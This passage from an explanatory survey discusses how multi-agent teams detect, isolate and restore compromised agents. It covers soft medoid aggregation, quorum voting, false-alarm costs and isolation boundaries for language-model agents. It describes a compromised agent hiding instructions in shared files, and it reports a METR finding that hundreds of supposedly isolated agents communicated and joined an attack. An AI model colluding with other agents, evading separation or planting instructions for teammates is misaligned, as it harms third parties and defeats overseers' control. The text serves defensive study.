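Suppose three honest agents propose the parameters (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their medoid is (0, 0), with a total distance of 7 to the other two. If a traitor proposes (30, 40), the plain average of all four is (8.25, 11), far from anything an honest agent proposed. The medoid moves to (0, 4), the honest proposal closest to the traitor's. An attacker can thus influence which honest agent the others copy, even when they never copy the attacker.

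The *soft medoid* reduces this effect by averaging all the proposals and giving more weight to the central ones. The weight of proposal $x_i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\right),$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how sharply weight falls with distance. With $T = 1$, the traitor's proposal gets practically no weight and the result is about (1.0, 2.0), compared with an honest average of (1, 1.33).

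Bhowmick and colleagues prove that both methods keep the result bounded, however extreme the false parameters are, as long as more than half of an agent's neighbourhood, including the agent itself, is honest. A bounded result can still be inaccurate, and they note that the proof doesn't cover how well a team under attack performs.

In the experiments, eight agents learned to control a simulated running robot or balance a pendulum. Each worked in its own copy of the environment, so a compromised agent could harm the others only through the parameters it shared. The attacker altered what one agent sent to a neighbour. On the running task, the soft medoid gave the highest average reward both with and without an attack, while performance with the plain medoid deteriorated under attack.

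The attacks were designed against plain averaging and against taking the median of each parameter, so the soft medoid has not yet been tested against an attacker that adapts to it. The network was also sparse, and four of the eight agents had only one neighbour. Such an agent has just two proposals to compare, and both are equally central. Neither method can protect it if that neighbour is compromised.

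### Who decides to isolate an agent

Each agent can filter messages for itself, but replanning and removal affect everyone, so the team needs a rule for deciding on them. Acting on the first alarm is fastest, but it lets any member expel any other, so a single compromised agent could remove its honest teammates one after another.

A quorum rule acts only when at least $q$ agents accuse the same teammate. Suppose $f$ of a team's $n$ members are compromised and lie together. To keep them from expelling an honest agent by themselves, $q$ must be at least $f+1$. The $n-f$ honest agents must also be able to reach the quorum without help, so $n - f$ must be at least $q$. Both are possible only if

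$$n \ge 2f + 1,$$

which means that more than half the team must be honest. With two traitors among five agents, the quorum has to be three and every honest agent has to vote for removal.

This assumes that every honest agent can see the suspect. In Multiwalker, where robots watch only their immediate neighbours, a robot at the end of the line has only one observer, so a quorum of two could never remove it.

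Mistakes by honest observers can also get an honest unit expelled. On the StarCraft map MMM, nine teammates watch each unit. Suppose one is a traitor that accuses an honest unit, and each of the other eight has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm per episode. A quorum of two would then expel the honest unit in 7.7% of episodes, because the traitor needs only one false alarm to reach the quorum. A quorum of three would do so in about 0.3%. Real observers' errors are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual but correct manoeuvre may surprise all of them.

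A larger quorum delays the response. If observers raise their alarms at steps 4, 9 and 15, the team acts at step 4 under a single-alarm rule and at step 15 under a quorum of three. Most papers report the time to the first alarm as the time to detection, so a team with a quorum would respond later than the reported times.

### What a false alarm costs

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even with a good detector. Suppose attackers attack one episode in 1,000, and the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 episodes it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

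Whether the team should remove the suspect depends on how well it can manage without it. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is correct, and assume that a traitor left in place always makes the team lose. Keeping the suspect then wins with probability $(1-p)W_{\text{full}}$, where $W_{\text{full}}$ is the honest team's normal win rate. Removing it wins with probability $W_{\text{removed}}$, whether or not it was a traitor. Removal is better when

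$$p > 1 - \frac{W_{\text{removed}}}{W_{\text{full}}}.$$

Lee, Kang and colleagues report win rates for ordinary StarCraft teams with one unit disabled, which give a rough value for $W_{\text{removed}}$. The table shows how certain each team would have to be.

| Map | Full team wins | One unit disabled | Certainty needed for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 98.8% | 80.8% | 18% |
| MMM | 98.6% | 51.0% | 48% |
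| 8m | 92.8% | 13.3% | 86% |
| 2s3z | 97.6% | 0.0% | Removal never helps |

An alarm that is correct 9% of the time doesn't justify removing the suspect on any of these maps. On 1c3s5z, the map most favorable to removal, removing the suspect at every alarm would lose about 180 battles in 100,000 through false alarms and save about 77 from traitors. Removal would save more battles than it lost if attackers struck in more than about one battle in 430. These figures overstate the benefit of removal, because they assume that every correct alarm identifies the right unit before the traitor has done any damage.

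If a second alarm's errors are independent of the first's, it raises the probability of an attack from 9% to 90%, enough to justify removal on every map in the table except 2s3z. Waiting for a second alarm may do little harm. Suppose a compromised agent lowers the team's chance of winning by one percentage point per step. With a 9% chance that the suspect is compromised, waiting ten more steps lowers the chance of winning by 0.9 points on average, while removing the suspect from a healthy team on 1c3s5z lowers it by 18 points.

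Waiting is dangerous when one action can decide the outcome, such as when a suspected robot is about to open a gate. The team could give that task to another robot and assign the suspect less important work. This limits the possible damage with little downside, and the team can reverse it if later evidence clears the suspect.

Wrongful removals can also weaken the protection from filtering. If each honest agent drops one honest neighbour, a 3-robust network may become 2-robust. W-MSR then loses its guarantee against one compromised neighbour, while the compromised agent remains in the team.

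### What tests of isolation measure

Few experiments follow a team from the alarm to the end of its task. The tests by Kazari and colleagues stop at the alarm, and Anand and Pappas's survey robots never acted on their trust values. Even if a detector identifies the compromised agent, the team might still fail at its task after removing it.

The tests by Figura and colleagues come closest to showing how much isolation helps, because they compare the same team's reward with and without the defence. Even with the defence, though, the compromised agent keeps acting and only its messages lose influence. The drone simulations with varying team sizes measured how smaller teams performed, but the missing drones had broken down rather than being removed after detection.

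In language-model teams, Miao and colleagues cut the links of agents that the detector flagged, and attacks then succeeded less often. The result shows that cutting links can limit the spread of a falsehood, but it does not measure how much useful work the team lost when an honest member was cut off by mistake.

A fuller test would remove the agent that the detector flags while the episode is still running, then measure the team's final reward. It would include episodes without an attack, in which every removal is a mistake, and attacked episodes in which the team removes the wrong agent. Comparing the results with those of a team that never removes anyone would show whether isolation helps.

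### Isolating language-model agents

A language-model agent can often influence its teammates without sending them a message, for example by writing to shared files, changing a common memory or running programs. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such routes by the boundary that an attack crosses first. The paper uses "isolation" to mean both separation that designers build in before an attack and containment of an attack. The table lists the paper's five boundaries.

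| Boundary | How isolation fails |
|---|---|
| User and agent | A user's text gains the authority of the system's own instructions |
| Agent and tool | The agent treats a tool's output or description as an instruction |
| Agent and execution | The system carries out the model's decisions without a check |
| Agent and agent | Agents accept each other's messages as trusted reasoning |
| System and environment | Outside content or stored state influences the system unchecked |

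Dropping the link to a compromised agent only partly closes the boundary between agents, and it leaves the agent's other access in place. Suppose a team stops reading messages from a compromised programming agent but lets it keep write access to the shared code. The agent can still hide an instruction in a file, and a teammate that opens the file may follow it. To isolate the agent, the operator also has to withdraw its access to files, tools and shared memory.

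Jing and colleagues argue that clear boundaries enforced by the system's structure protect agents better than instructions in their prompts. An agent that can only read the files it needs has fewer ways to do harm, even if nobody has noticed that it is compromised. For defences between agents, they favour separate memories, limited privileges and monitoring of how messages spread, and suggest that these may last longer than general text filters. Their survey doesn't test the five boundaries against each other, so it is more useful for identifying which routes to close than for judging how much closing each one helps.

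Designers can also be wrong about which agents are separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into an incident at OpenAI, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 of them had joined an attack on another company. This weakens the assumption that only one agent will be compromised. When most of a group misbehaves, neither a quorum nor a filter set for one compromised neighbour can protect it, so someone outside the group must be able to stop it.

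### Bringing an agent back

A team that removes compromised agents without restoring them gradually shrinks. If an attacker can move from one robot to another and the team expels each victim in turn, a ten-robot team would have five members left after five moves, and the attacker would still be active.

An agent restored too early can spread a false value even though it is honest again. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) studies attackers that move through a network and treats the agents they leave behind as "recovering". It finds that such attackers can easily defeat filters designed for attackers that stay put. In the altitude example, suppose an attacker makes one drone report 90 metres and then moves to another, which also starts reporting 90. The first drone is honest again but still holds the false value. A neighbour at 20 metres now receives 18, 19, 22, 90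 and 90, which includes two false values although there is only one attacker. With $F = 1$, it discards 18 and only one of the 90s, and moves to 37.75 metres.

The team could avoid this by keeping a recovering drone silent until it has replaced its value with one based on its neighbours' reports. The team could also use a larger $F$ for a while, if its network is robust enough.

Language-model agents are harder to restore because they leave traces in other agents' memories. Jing and colleagues point out that shared memory and the links between agents make an attack much harder to undo. Restarting the compromised agent with a clean memory is not enough if a teammate has stored its false claim, since the restarted agent may read the claim and believe it. The operator has to find every copy of the claim and everything the team concluded from it, but current methods for tracing failures often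 miss the step where the error began.

A restored agent also needs a way to regain influence. If an operator has changed the agent's policy, observers need new recordings of its honest behaviour before they can judge it. Until then, the team can give it tasks that others can check or redo, and restore its permissions one at a time.
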